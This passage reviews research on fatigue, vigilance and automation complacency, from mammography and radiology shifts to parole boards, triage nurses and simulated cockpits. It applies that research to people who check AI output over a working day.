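The researchers explain their results with Wolfe's multiple-decision model, which he developed to explain the prevalence effect. In this model, a reader picks out a suspicious area, decides whether it looks enough like cancer to report, and moves on to another area if it doesn't. She stops when further searching no longer seems worthwhile, a point the model calls the "quitting threshold". The researchers propose that the longer readers work, the more evidence they demand before calling an area cancer and the sooner they stop searching. This would explain why readers recalled fewer women and worked faster while d′ stayed about the same.

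A stricter criterion should lower hits as well as false alarms, so anyone using the model has to explain why readers didn't clearly miss more cancers. The researchers suggest that English readers start out so willing to recall women that, when they become stricter, they mainly stop recalling those with minimal signs of cancer.

The loss might also have been too small to detect. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of women without cancer at the start of a working day and 3.5% after 90 cases. If a reader began with a hit rate of 80% and her d′ stayed the same, this change in criterion would lower her hit rate to about 76%. She would find 5% fewer cancers, a drop well within the study's confidence interval. Among 100,000 women, about 1,000 of whom have cancer, she would recall nearly 1,200 fewer healthy women and miss about 40 more cancers, some of which the second reader would catch. Whether that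 is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

Stopping the search early could also cause misses, but the effect may be small for experts. They can often sense at first glance, sometimes within a quarter of a second, that something is wrong with a mammogram, and this impression guides them to the areas most worth examining.

Breaks partly reset the criterion. Experts began with a recall rate of about 5% after at least eight hours away from reading, and about 4.7% when the researchers counted every break of 20 minutes or more. On this evidence, a person checking AI output might wrongly flag more correct answers in the first half-hour of the morning than at any other time, and a lower flag rate later in the morning wouldn't show that the person had stopped paying attention.

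### A small decline in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme. As in England, false alarms fell and reading got faster as a batch went on. But the estimated hit rate also fell, from 88.6% at the 10th case to 87.7% at the 60th, 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th. Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 cases, whereas the English researchers would let experts read up to 200 if they wished.

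The two sets of results are closer than these recommendations imply. In Norway, individual radiologists found 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the tenth case and 3.6 at the two-hundredth, a drop of 10%. The best estimate from England was a drop of about 8% over 200 cases, though this could be due to chance.

The English study controlled the order of cases better. Norwegian radiologists sometimes seem to have read suspicious cases first, since the first three cases in a batch were about twice as likely to yield a cancer as those after the sixty-sixth. Backmann and colleagues left out the first three cases, but if radiologists also moved other obvious cancers forward, the later cancers would have been harder to spot on average. Their study also counted a miss only when the other radiologist had spotted the cancer, so its hit rates are too high throughout.

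Faster reading may explain part of the Norwegian decline. The median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimated that this accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers found. Harder images may also call for smaller batches. Each scan in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* contains more images than a mammogram, and overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 scans in a batch.

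### Pauses, expertise and the second reader

Short batches can't explain why English readers showed no clear decline. The trial's batches usually took about half an hour, but the later analysis followed sessions of up to 200 cases, which take two hours at the median of 36 seconds per case.

A more serious objection is that a reader could pause for 15 minutes without ending a "session". The researchers found the same pattern with a 10-minute limit, but that still allowed nine-minute pauses. In Helton and Russell's experiments, less than two minutes of rest improved detection. The study therefore shows that experts who pause when they like can keep up their hit rate fairly well, but not that people can read for two hours without stopping.

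Readers also chose when to end a session. A reader might carry on to 200 cases only on days when she felt alert, and comparing sessions of the same length doesn't remove this selection. The researchers regard the freedom to stop as one likely reason for the good results and want screening programmes to preserve it. Someone who has to clear a fixed queue of AI answers by five o'clock has less freedom to choose when to stop.

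English readers are also unusually experienced. Each must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they audit their results against those of their peers. Unlike participants in laboratory studies, they know that a miss could lead to a death. But Norwegian radiologists, who are also specialists reading real mammograms, showed a small decline. Expertise and high stakes may reduce the decline, but they don't reliably prevent it.

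A second reader could affect the results in two ways. One reader might copy the other's decision, which was possible in 30 of the 46 centres. The 2024 analysis avoided this problem by using only the first reader's decisions. Readers might also relax because a colleague will check the same images. That could lower their hit rate, but probably from the first case onwards, so it would be unlikely to produce or hide a trend. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 screenings, found that first readers alone would have detected 616 cancers. Second readers detected another 82 that the first readers had missed, by recalling 612 more women.

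The results also mostly describe people for whom reading was a small part of the working day, a limitation that matters more for people who check AI output all day. The typical English reader examined two batches a day, with images from about 70 women, which takes well under an hour and a half at the average pace. Some readers did far more.

### Errors late in long shifts

Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, studied a company whose radiologists interpret scans remotely for hospitals. Of the 2,922,377 examinations in its records, 4,294 (0.15%) had a major discrepancy, meaning that a later review differed seriously from the first interpretation. Discrepancies were more common late in shifts and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a discrepancy were also busier, averaging 119 examinations compared with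 68 across all shifts.

The difference in volume is almost no evidence of fatigue, because a busy shift offers more chances to make a mistake. If every examination carried the same small risk, a shift's chance of containing an error would be proportional to its number of examinations. The expected volume of a shift with an error would then exceed the mean volume by the variance divided by the mean. With a mean of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.24, the expected volume is about 121 examinations, almost exactly what Hanna and colleagues found.

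According to Health Imaging, shifts with discrepancies lasted 8.97 hours on average and those without lasted 7.98. Longer shifts leave more time for errors, so shifts with an error would average about 8.85 hours even if the risk per hour were constant. (The study's abstract instead gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift when errors occurred, which is hard to reconcile with shifts of this length.) The late peak in errors is better evidence of fatigue than the difference in shift length, provided that radiologists didn't also read more examinations in those hours.

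Ruutiainen and colleagues (2013), in *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, could calculate a rate for each part of the shift. They examined 8,062 reports that radiology residents (doctors in training) wrote during 12-hour night shifts. Senior radiologists reviewed all the reports and found 79 major discrepancies. The table gives approximate numbers calculated from the published percentages, which leave out about 100 reports.

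| Hours into the shift | Reports | Major discrepancies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 560 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,223 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,798 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6 to 8 | 1,583 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 8 to 10 | 1,610 | 12 | 0.7% |
| 10 to 12 | 1,185 | 23 | 1.9% |

The rate roughly doubled in the last two hours, from about 1% to 2%, with no sign of a gradual rise before that. The increase remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan, the patient's location and the number of examinations in the shift. However, it is based on only 23 errors, compared with about ten expected at the earlier rate. The last two hours also came at the end of a night without normal sleep, so Ruutiainen and colleagues could not tell whether the length of the shift or the body clock caused the increase.

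The same hospital then shortened its night shifts to ten hours. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reports that major discrepancies fell from 1.0% to 0.5% and that the late peak disappeared, except for a modest one in CT scans. Removing the last two hours explains only part of that drop. Residents had written about 15% of their reports in those hours, with a discrepancy rate of 1.8%, so cutting them would have lowered the overall rate only to about 0.86%. Residents may have worked better all night because they had fewer hours ahead of them. Other things may also have changed between the first half of 2010 and the second, such as which residents were on call.

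### Day, evening and night

Testing radiologists on a fixed set of images before and after work can separate the effects of fatigue from those of changes in the cases. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe several such experiments. In one, 40 radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another, residents became slightly worse at finding nodules in chest scans after a day's work (from 79% to 75%), but fully qualified radiologists did not. A third experiment found that tired radiologists detected major fractures as well as rested ones from earlier studies. Night shifts had a much larger effect, with twelve radiologists and residents scoring 0.926 during the day and 0.806 on the morning after an overnight shift.

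In a study by Patel and colleagues of 10,090 body CT scans, 32 radiologists in advanced training made errors in 2% of the scans they read during the day and 3% of those they read at night, according to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*. Radiology Business reports that they had less to do at night, so a heavier workload doesn't explain the difference.

Night work doesn't always lead to more errors. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior radiologists corrected their juniors' emergency reports no more often at night than by day. The hospital requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift, and the juniors wrote about 20 reports an hour at night compared with 26 by day. The rest, the lighter load or both may have prevented extra errors.

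The evidence on ordinary evenings is mixed. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an analysis of part of the English trial's data in which readers recalled slightly more women in the evening than at other times, with no clear difference in cancers found. Recall falls during a session, so this evening rise isn't simply a continuation of the changes that begin in the morning. In Norway, by contrast, Backmann and colleagues report that an earlier study found a falling hit rate and fewer false alarms over the day.

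### Minutes in a batch and hours in a shift

The mammography studies measure how readers change between breaks. Readers settle into a criterion, work faster and perhaps search less, and a break partly reverses these changes. Ten hours into a night shift, readers are also affected by how long they have been awake and by their body clock, which a break does not reset.

An analysis by position in a batch can also miss a decline over the day. Suppose a checker works through six batches of AI answers, catching 85% of errors in each of the first five and 75% in the last, with her rate constant within each batch. If her employer averages the six batches by position, the result is about 83% at every position, and the drop in the last batch doesn't show.

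Mammogram readers and residents on call also do different kinds of work. A mammogram reader answers one question about images of one part of the body, usually for a healthy woman who can wait a few days for the result. A resident on call interprets many kinds of scan for many possible injuries and illnesses, often while an emergency department waits. A discrepancy in a resident's report can be a missed finding, a false alarm or a misinterpreted finding. Even if mammogram readers worked for twelve hours, their errors might not change over the shift in the same way as residents' errors.

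To find out whether people can check AI output all day, an employer would have to compare whole batches checked at different hours. Each batch would need the same mix of answers, and ideally starting times would be staggered.

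## Decisions from morning to evening: courts, clinics and a laboratory workday

Like people who check AI output, judges, doctors and nurses decide one case after another all day. Many studies of their work look for decision fatigue, a drift towards easy or default choices after many decisions. For people checking AI answers, the easy choice is usually to approve, because flagging an answer means explaining what is wrong with it. If decision fatigue affects them, they will probably flag fewer answers as the day goes on, including fewer of the faulty ones.

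### Parole hearings in Israel

The best-known evidence comes from two Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack break and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

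Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had depleted the judges' mental resources, so they defaulted to the easier option of leaving things as they were. Granting a request did take longer, at 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2 for a refusal, and the written ruling was almost twice as long.

The fall to almost zero exaggerates what happened to most prisoners. Only long sessions had a twelfth or thirteenth case, so the last points on the graph represent few rulings. When only 80% of the cases in each session are counted, the drop was about 45 percentage points. Nearly half of the "refusals" were postponements, typically of about a month, so a judge who put off a difficult case because lunch was near would count as having refused it.

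### Case order and the timing of breaks

The study's conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved, and concluded that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners were less likely to get parole, so the share of favourable rulings would fall during a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but did not report whether it was as large.

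*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed that sensible scheduling could also produce a similar curve. Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. The simulated judge always ruled correctly, worked in sessions of up to an hour, and left any case that would overrun until after the break.

Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit into the end of a session. With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits, and about 36% of the cases the judge hears end favourably. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases she hears is then

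(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. The long case that she left becomes the first one after the break, which raises the share at the start of the next session.

This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues report that judges knew no details of it in advance. Without such guesses, Glöckner's simulated drop was only about 15 points, and it arose mainly because he copied the Danziger team's practice of leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session. He estimates that scheduling could account for 15 to 45 points of the original drop. He also finds it hard to explain why judges were so lenient at the start of the day, when they had no cases left over from an earlier session.

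Two of the original researchers have since collected more data from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings. The share of prisoners getting parole fell from 60% to around 30% within a session. The analysis excluded postponed cases and kept the last cases of each session, so neither counting postponements nor omitting the last cases can explain the decline. The decline also remained after accounting for lawyers, and the study found little support for several predictions of Glöckner's account. After adjustment, each further case lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases.

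Judges on these boards therefore probably became somewhat harsher between breaks, though by much less than the famous graph suggests. Confidentiality agreements prevent the researchers from sharing the data, so outsiders cannot check the analysis. The pattern may not apply to other courts. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges that found the opposite trend, with earlier applicants of the day less likely to be granted asylum. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that legal writers use the doubtful "hungry judge" effect to argue for automated decision aids.

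Even a real shift towards refusal wouldn't show that the judges' decisions got worse, just as a lower flag rate doesn't show that a checker has become less accurate. Because leniency returned after each break, the parole data are more informative about the time since a break than about the time since morning.

### Depleted willpower

Danziger and colleagues based their explanation on the theory of ego depletion, in which self-control and decision-making draw on a limited supply of willpower. In the usual experiment, people do a short task that requires self-control, then a second one. If the first task uses up willpower, they should do worse on the second than people who began with an easier task.

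Early experiments seemed to support the theory, but large replications found almost no effect. Glöckner cites one from 2016 in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found a difference between the groups of 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues reported a similar result, 0.06 standard deviations, from 36 laboratories. By comparison, Glöckner calculates that a drop in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. If depletion affected judges as little as it affected people in these replications, it could explain hardly any of the drop.

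Given the replications, researchers who find a trend over a working day can't treat ego depletion as an established explanation for it. A full day of work could still have an effect, because the first tasks in the replications lasted only minutes.

### Doctors and nurses

Healthcare accounts for 13 of the 23 articles in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*. One of the best-known findings in this field comes from *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder and colleagues, 2014), which examined almost 22,000 primary care visits for coughs, sore throats and similar infections. The odds that a patient left with an antibiotic were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. If doctors prescribed antibiotics to 40% of these patients in the first hour, they would prescribe them to about 46% in the fourth. According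 to *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, the usual explanation is that a prescription satisfies the patient, shortens the visit and takes less thought. Another study found that doctors prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day.

Researchers often have to decide which choice counts as the easy one. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, benzodiazepines (a type of sedative) and opioids. In an orthopaedic clinic, the share of patients recommended for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day, and Persson and colleagues interpreted this as decision fatigue. Each interpretation is reasonable, but if doing more and doing less can both count as evidence of fatigue, a researcher who looks at enough outcomes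 will probably find some.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, reduced this freedom by fixing their predictions and methods before obtaining the data. They studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). They predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because a high rating is a safe choice when finding out more takes effort. They also predicted that tired nurses would more often fall back on the rating they usually gave for the caller's type of complaint.

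Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Decision fatigue could explain this rise, but the callers also change over the day. For example, people with urgent problems may be more likely to call when ordinary clinics are closed.

Andersson and colleagues therefore compared nurses who were taking calls at the same time. In the afternoon, nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls. Those on the afternoon shift had been working for just over half an hour and had handled about four. Both groups took callers from the same queue, so differences between callers shouldn't affect the comparison.

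The nurses near the end of their shift gave ratings 0.07 points higher than the fresh nurses did, with a 95% credible interval from about zero to 0.15. They chose their usual rating about 50% of the time, compared with about 48% for the fresh nurses, a difference that could also be due to chance. In a second comparison, nurses gave slightly lower ratings just before a break than just after it, the opposite of the effect expected from decision fatigue.

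In all four tests, the researchers calculated that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. For the urgency ratings on overlapping shifts, this ratio overstates the evidence against an effect. The ratio depends on how large an effect decision fatigue is assumed to have, and the researchers treated effects of ten points as plausible on a scale from 0 to 4. If they had assumed shifts of around a tenth of a point, the same result would favour decision fatigue by about three to one. The interval is a better guide, and it shows that any effect on urgency ratings was small. The main tests are also less precise than the study's total of 231,076 calls suggests, because each used between about 2,800 and 9,600.

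For error checking, a more important limitation is that nobody recorded whether the ratings were correct. Suppose a tired nurse rates one serious case too low and one harmless case too high. Her average rating could stay the same even though her judgement has got worse. The nurses also had software to guide them through symptoms, and they couldn't skip a caller the way a checker can approve an AI answer unread.

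### A workday in the laboratory

In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler and colleagues (2022) kept people working in a laboratory for more than six hours. Twenty-four did hard letter tasks that required remembering earlier letters or switching frequently between rules, and another 16 did easier versions. At intervals, everyone also made choices about rewards, such as whether to take a smaller sum now or a larger one later, and whether to make a greater effort for more money.

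As the day went on, people in the hard group increasingly chose the rewards that came sooner or took less effort. Their pupils also widened less while they were choosing, which suggests they put less effort into the choice. The easy group spent the same six hours at work in the laboratory but didn't show these changes, so the difficulty of the tasks probably explains the difference between the groups.

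The researchers also used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that estimates the concentration of chemicals in the brain. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate, which nerve cells use to signal to each other, in the lateral prefrontal cortex. This region helps people keep a goal in mind and resist automatic responses. The visual cortex did not show this difference between the groups. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that demanding work causes glutamate to build up, that too much of it may be harmful, and that the brain limits the build-up by making further control feel like more effort.

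The experiment supports the first part of this explanation better than the rest. Nobody changed the amount of glutamate to see whether people's choices would change, so the build-up could be a by-product of hard work rather than the reason people avoided effort. The scan also measures all the glutamate in a block of tissue and cannot show whether it has collected outside the cells, where an excess would do harm. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* found that people with intermediate glutamate levels in a different frontal region exerted the most mental effort. That study compared different people rather than the same people over a day, but it is a reason not to assume that more glutamate always means less effort.

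The effect on choices also needs further testing in larger groups. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, gave people 60 to 90 minutes of taxing tasks and compared them with people who watched relaxing videos. They describe the result as less stable preferences rather than a steady shift towards easy rewards.

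Wiehler's results don't show that people miss more errors after a hard day, because taking a smaller reward sooner isn't a mistake. A checker who is less willing to make an effort at five o'clock might open fewer source documents, and so miss errors she could still have found. This fits the opportunity-cost account of short vigils, in which people withhold effort, but over a whole day.

### Hours awake and the body clock

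Wiehler and colleagues held the time of day and the hours of work constant across their groups. Outside the laboratory, alertness also depends on how long a person has been awake and on her body clock. *A Two Process Model of Sleep Regulation* (Borbély, 1982) combines the two in a model in which pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and falls while she sleeps. The body clock in this model promotes wakefulness at some hours and sleep at others, regardless of how long she has been up.

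Later versions of the model specify how fast the pressure builds up. If S₀ is the pressure on waking, as a share of the maximum, then the pressure after t hours awake is

S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

Suppose a checker gets up at seven with a sleep pressure of 20%. It rises to about 54% by five in the afternoon and about 67% by eleven at night, which on its own would make her less alert as the day goes on. But her body clock promotes wakefulness more strongly over the same hours, peaking in the evening, so the two effects largely cancel out and her alertness stays fairly steady. Late at night the clock starts to promote sleep while the pressure keeps rising, so if she is still working at four in the morning, both make her sleepy.

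Researchers can separate the effects of hours awake from those of the body clock by having people live on 28-hour days in dim light, without clocks or daylight. The body clock can't adjust to such long days, so over several weeks people are awake for different lengths of time at every point in its cycle. In these experiments, both factors affect performance, and long wakefulness impairs it most during the body's night.

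Researchers often measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance task, the stopwatch reaction task on which older adults slowed less than students. It usually lasts ten minutes. Researchers count responses that take longer than half a second as lapses, although a person may respond slowly without having stopped paying attention altogether. People hardly improve with practice, so researchers can repeat the test many times over several days.

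Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, used it to study 48 healthy adults. For two weeks, some could spend eight hours a night in bed, others six and others four. Another group went without sleep for three nights. Lapses increased day after day in the six-hour and four-hour groups, and by the end these people performed as badly on some measures as people who had missed one or two nights of sleep. They rated themselves as only slightly sleepier, so they seemed largely unaware of how impaired they were. The researchers estimated that lapses began to accumulate once people had been awake for more than about 16 hours in a day.

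An ordinary day shift ends well before that limit. A checker who sleeps only six hours a night during the week may still be impaired by Friday, even if she never works late, and asking her whether she feels sleepy won't reliably reveal it. But a reaction test can't measure how many wrong figures she would miss.

### Accident risk by hour

Accident records cover many more working hours than laboratory studies. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, combined studies that adjusted for the number of people at work. Accident risk stayed fairly level for the first eight hours of a shift, apart from a small rise between the second and fifth hours. It then rose at an increasing rate, and in the twelfth hour it was more than double the average for the first eight. The late rise in radiology residents' errors on 12-hour night shifts fits this pattern.

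Risk was also about 18% higher on afternoon shifts and 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. It rose over successive nights, to about 36% above the first night by the fourth. The increase over successive day shifts was about half as large.

Folkard and Tucker describe a car assembly plant where people worked two hours at a time between breaks. The risk of an accident roughly doubled from the first half-hour of these periods to the last, then fell again after the break. Within a normal shift, the time since the last break therefore seems to have mattered more than the hours worked.

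These figures mostly concern injuries in industry, which depend on machinery and physical tiredness as well as attention. Accident records also leave out the faults that workers miss without hurting anyone. The figures are therefore better evidence of when tired people get hurt than of when they stop noticing mistakes.

### An ordinary day shift

There is no good evidence of a large general decline in judgement by the end of a day shift of about eight hours among people who have slept well and take breaks. The best-controlled field comparison, of the Swedish nurses, found at most a small change in their ratings after more than six hours, and accident risk is roughly level over the same period. Smaller declines remain possible, particularly after unusually demanding work. The evidence of harm is much stronger for night shifts, very long shifts and lack of sleep.

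An employer who wants AI output checked in the evening would therefore do better to bring in someone who starts at 2 p.m. than to keep the morning checker on for a twelfth hour. The change of shift will help less if neither has slept enough. The employer would still need to measure how many errors each checker catches, because none of these studies measured how accurately people check text for rare errors over a whole day.

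## Watching automation that rarely fails: simulated cockpits and self-driving cars

The Swedish nurses had software to guide them, but they rated each caller themselves. Someone who checks AI output starts with a machine's answer, which is usually right. Pilots have supervised machines like this for decades, and drivers of partly automated cars now do too. They can miss a failure because their attention has faded or because they have come to rely on the machine.

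### Complacency, bias and fading vigilance

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the manual NASA used to classify reports of aircraft incidents, which describes complacency as self-satisfaction resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The assumption has to be unjustified because a pilot who rarely looks at an instrument that almost never fails may be using her time well.

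Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the system's bad advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

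Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla check AI answers against a refund policy. From the start of the day, Anna opens the policy for only one answer in ten, because the model did well last week. If the model still makes frequent mistakes, she is complacent. Ben opens the policy every time, but by 9:40 he is reading without taking much in, which is a vigilance decrement. Carla notices that an answer allows 60 days for a refund where the policy allows 30. She assumes the model is right because of some exception and approves the answer, which is automation bias.

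Only Ben's problem takes time on task to develop, and a break should help him. Anna needs to know how often the model is wrong, and she won't learn that from a break. But trust can also build up during a session, so a fall in detection doesn't by itself show that attention has faded. A better test is to compare people who have worked equally long with machines that behave differently.

### Constant and variable reliability

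Parasuraman and his colleagues ran such a test with 24 adults, who operated a simulated aircraft on a computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges for them. The pointer on one of the gauges drifted off centre sixteen times every ten minutes. When the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

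For some people, the software's reliability stayed constant, with either 14 of the 16 faults caught in every ten-minute block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both arrangements left people an average of 4.5 faults to find every ten minutes.

People with variable software soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with constant software kept missing many. The difference wasn't clear in the first ten minutes but was significant in each of the eleven blocks that followed. In a later article covering 40 people in two experiments, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) likewise found that the gap opened after about 20 minutes.

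Everyone had spent equally long on the task, so time on task alone can't explain the gap. People worked in four sessions of three blocks each, and the gap was already there in the first block of sessions two, three and four. A simple vigilance decrement should have eased after the pause between sessions.

The researchers had predicted this result from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and they keep that view if the device behaves the same way each time. They have no reason to reconsider their view of software that always misses the same share of faults, but they do if the software gets noticeably worse every twenty minutes.

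For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the software's fault detection, so people had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. Those who had worked with software of constant reliability improved, but still did worse than the others. A checker who is used to a steady AI model might likewise be slow to adjust if an update made the model much worse, even when errors were frequent.

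### Competition for attention

In the 1993 article, people who had nothing to do except watch the gauges detected the faults very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software's reliability varied. Complacency in this simulation therefore depended on having other work to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey built on this result in a 2010 review, which attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. When a machine seems to work well, people shift their attention from it to other tasks. They may stop looking at the gauges, or look without taking in what they see. If nothing goes wrong as a result, they attend to the machine even less, which Parasuraman and Manzey compare to learned carelessness.

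Another experiment in the 1992 report fits this account. Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time for ten minutes. When software handled tracking or fuel, people responded faster to faults on the gauges, and when it handled the gauges or fuel, they tracked the target better. People seem to have used the attention that automation freed for the tasks they still did by hand. The benefit shrank with practice, and people performed no worse when they returned to manual control.

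The experimenters also had the software make occasional small errors and later asked people which ones they had noticed. People reported 50% of the errors for tracking, 40% for the gauges and 25% for fuel. Some people may have noticed an error but forgotten it before they were asked, so these figures probably understate how many they noticed.

Someone whose only job is to read AI answers may therefore be less prone to complacency than someone who approves them while also replying to customers. But a person can check four gauges at a glance. Checking a long answer against a policy takes effort even without a second task, so a reviewer is still tempted to skip the policy.

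### One failure in a session

Aircraft systems fail far less often than the software in these experiments, which missed at least two faults every ten minutes. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once. People who were also doing other flight tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Fading attention could explain this result, but so could trust that grew while the automation worked.

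In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and tested whether they could detect a single failure over three sessions. The more reliable the system was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worst for the displays that took the most thought to check.

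The role of trust is less certain than this suggests. Bailey (2004) reports in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* that people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less well. But a more reliable system also fails less often, so the prevalence effect alone could lower detection, even if trust rises at the same time. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the number of failures constant and changing only what people believe about the system.

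Reliability doesn't always matter this much. In the 1992 experiment, people detected about as many of the faults the software missed when it was 87.5% reliable as when it was 56.25% reliable. In a later experiment, 96 people supervised several displays at once. They detected failures about equally well at reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, but did worse when their workload was high. They also overlooked silent failures, in which the automation raised no alarm, about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. A false alarm gives people something to examine, but a silent failure, such as the wrong figure in a fluent AI answer, looks the same as normal operation.

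These results may mean that detection suffers mainly when a system is so reliable that people hardly ever see it fail, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. For example, people who watched several displays side by side may not have kept track of which was most reliable.

Fewer errors can get through with a more reliable machine even when people monitor it less well. Suppose an AI model gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong and the checker catches 80% of them, so 10 errors reach customers. If the company switches to a model that gets only 5 wrong, and the checker relaxes and catches 30%, about 4 errors reach customers. Even if she caught none, only 5 would reach them, half as many as before.

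The danger comes when reliability drops and nobody tells her. If an update brings the model back to 50 errors per 1,000 and she still catches 30% of them, 35 errors reach customers, more than three times as many as at the start. The kind of error can also change without showing up in the average. If the new model's few mistakes are more serious or harder to recognise, 4 of them may do more harm than the earlier 10.

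### When checking less is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that many experiments on complacency don't show that people did anything wrong. A person with several tasks can't look at everything all the time, and it makes sense to look less often at something that rarely fails. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some faults. If faults last ten seconds and she looks at the gauges every 20, she will catch only half of them. Whether she looks often enough depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and what else she could be doing.

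By this standard, an experimenter can't prove complacency from a low detection rate without also working out how often people should have looked. The objection has some force against the 1992 experiment, in which people were told to focus on tracking and fuel because software would handle the gauges. They also had to supervise the software, but a fault they missed corrected itself after ten seconds.

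Still, sensible division of attention doesn't fully explain the results. Software that left people with seven faults every ten minutes needed much more supervision than software that left them with two. If people had matched their effort to the software's record, those with the worse software should have caught a larger share of the faults, but the experiment found no significant difference. The groups were small, perhaps six people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The people with variable software also had good reason to look more often, since the last ten minutes weren't a reliable guide to the next.

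For a checker of AI answers, we can write the standard down. Checking an answer is worth the trouble if

p × h × L > k

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, h is the probability that a check finds the error, L is the harm that finding it prevents and k is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes £2 of her time and finds 80% of errors, and an error that reaches a customer costs £300. Checking then pays if more than about 0.83% of answers are wrong, or one in 120. With one wrong answer in 50, each check saves £4.80 on average, so skipping checks would be complacent. With one in 500, each check saves only 48 pence, and on these figures the company would do better to have her check a sample, or only the answers where an error would be expensive.

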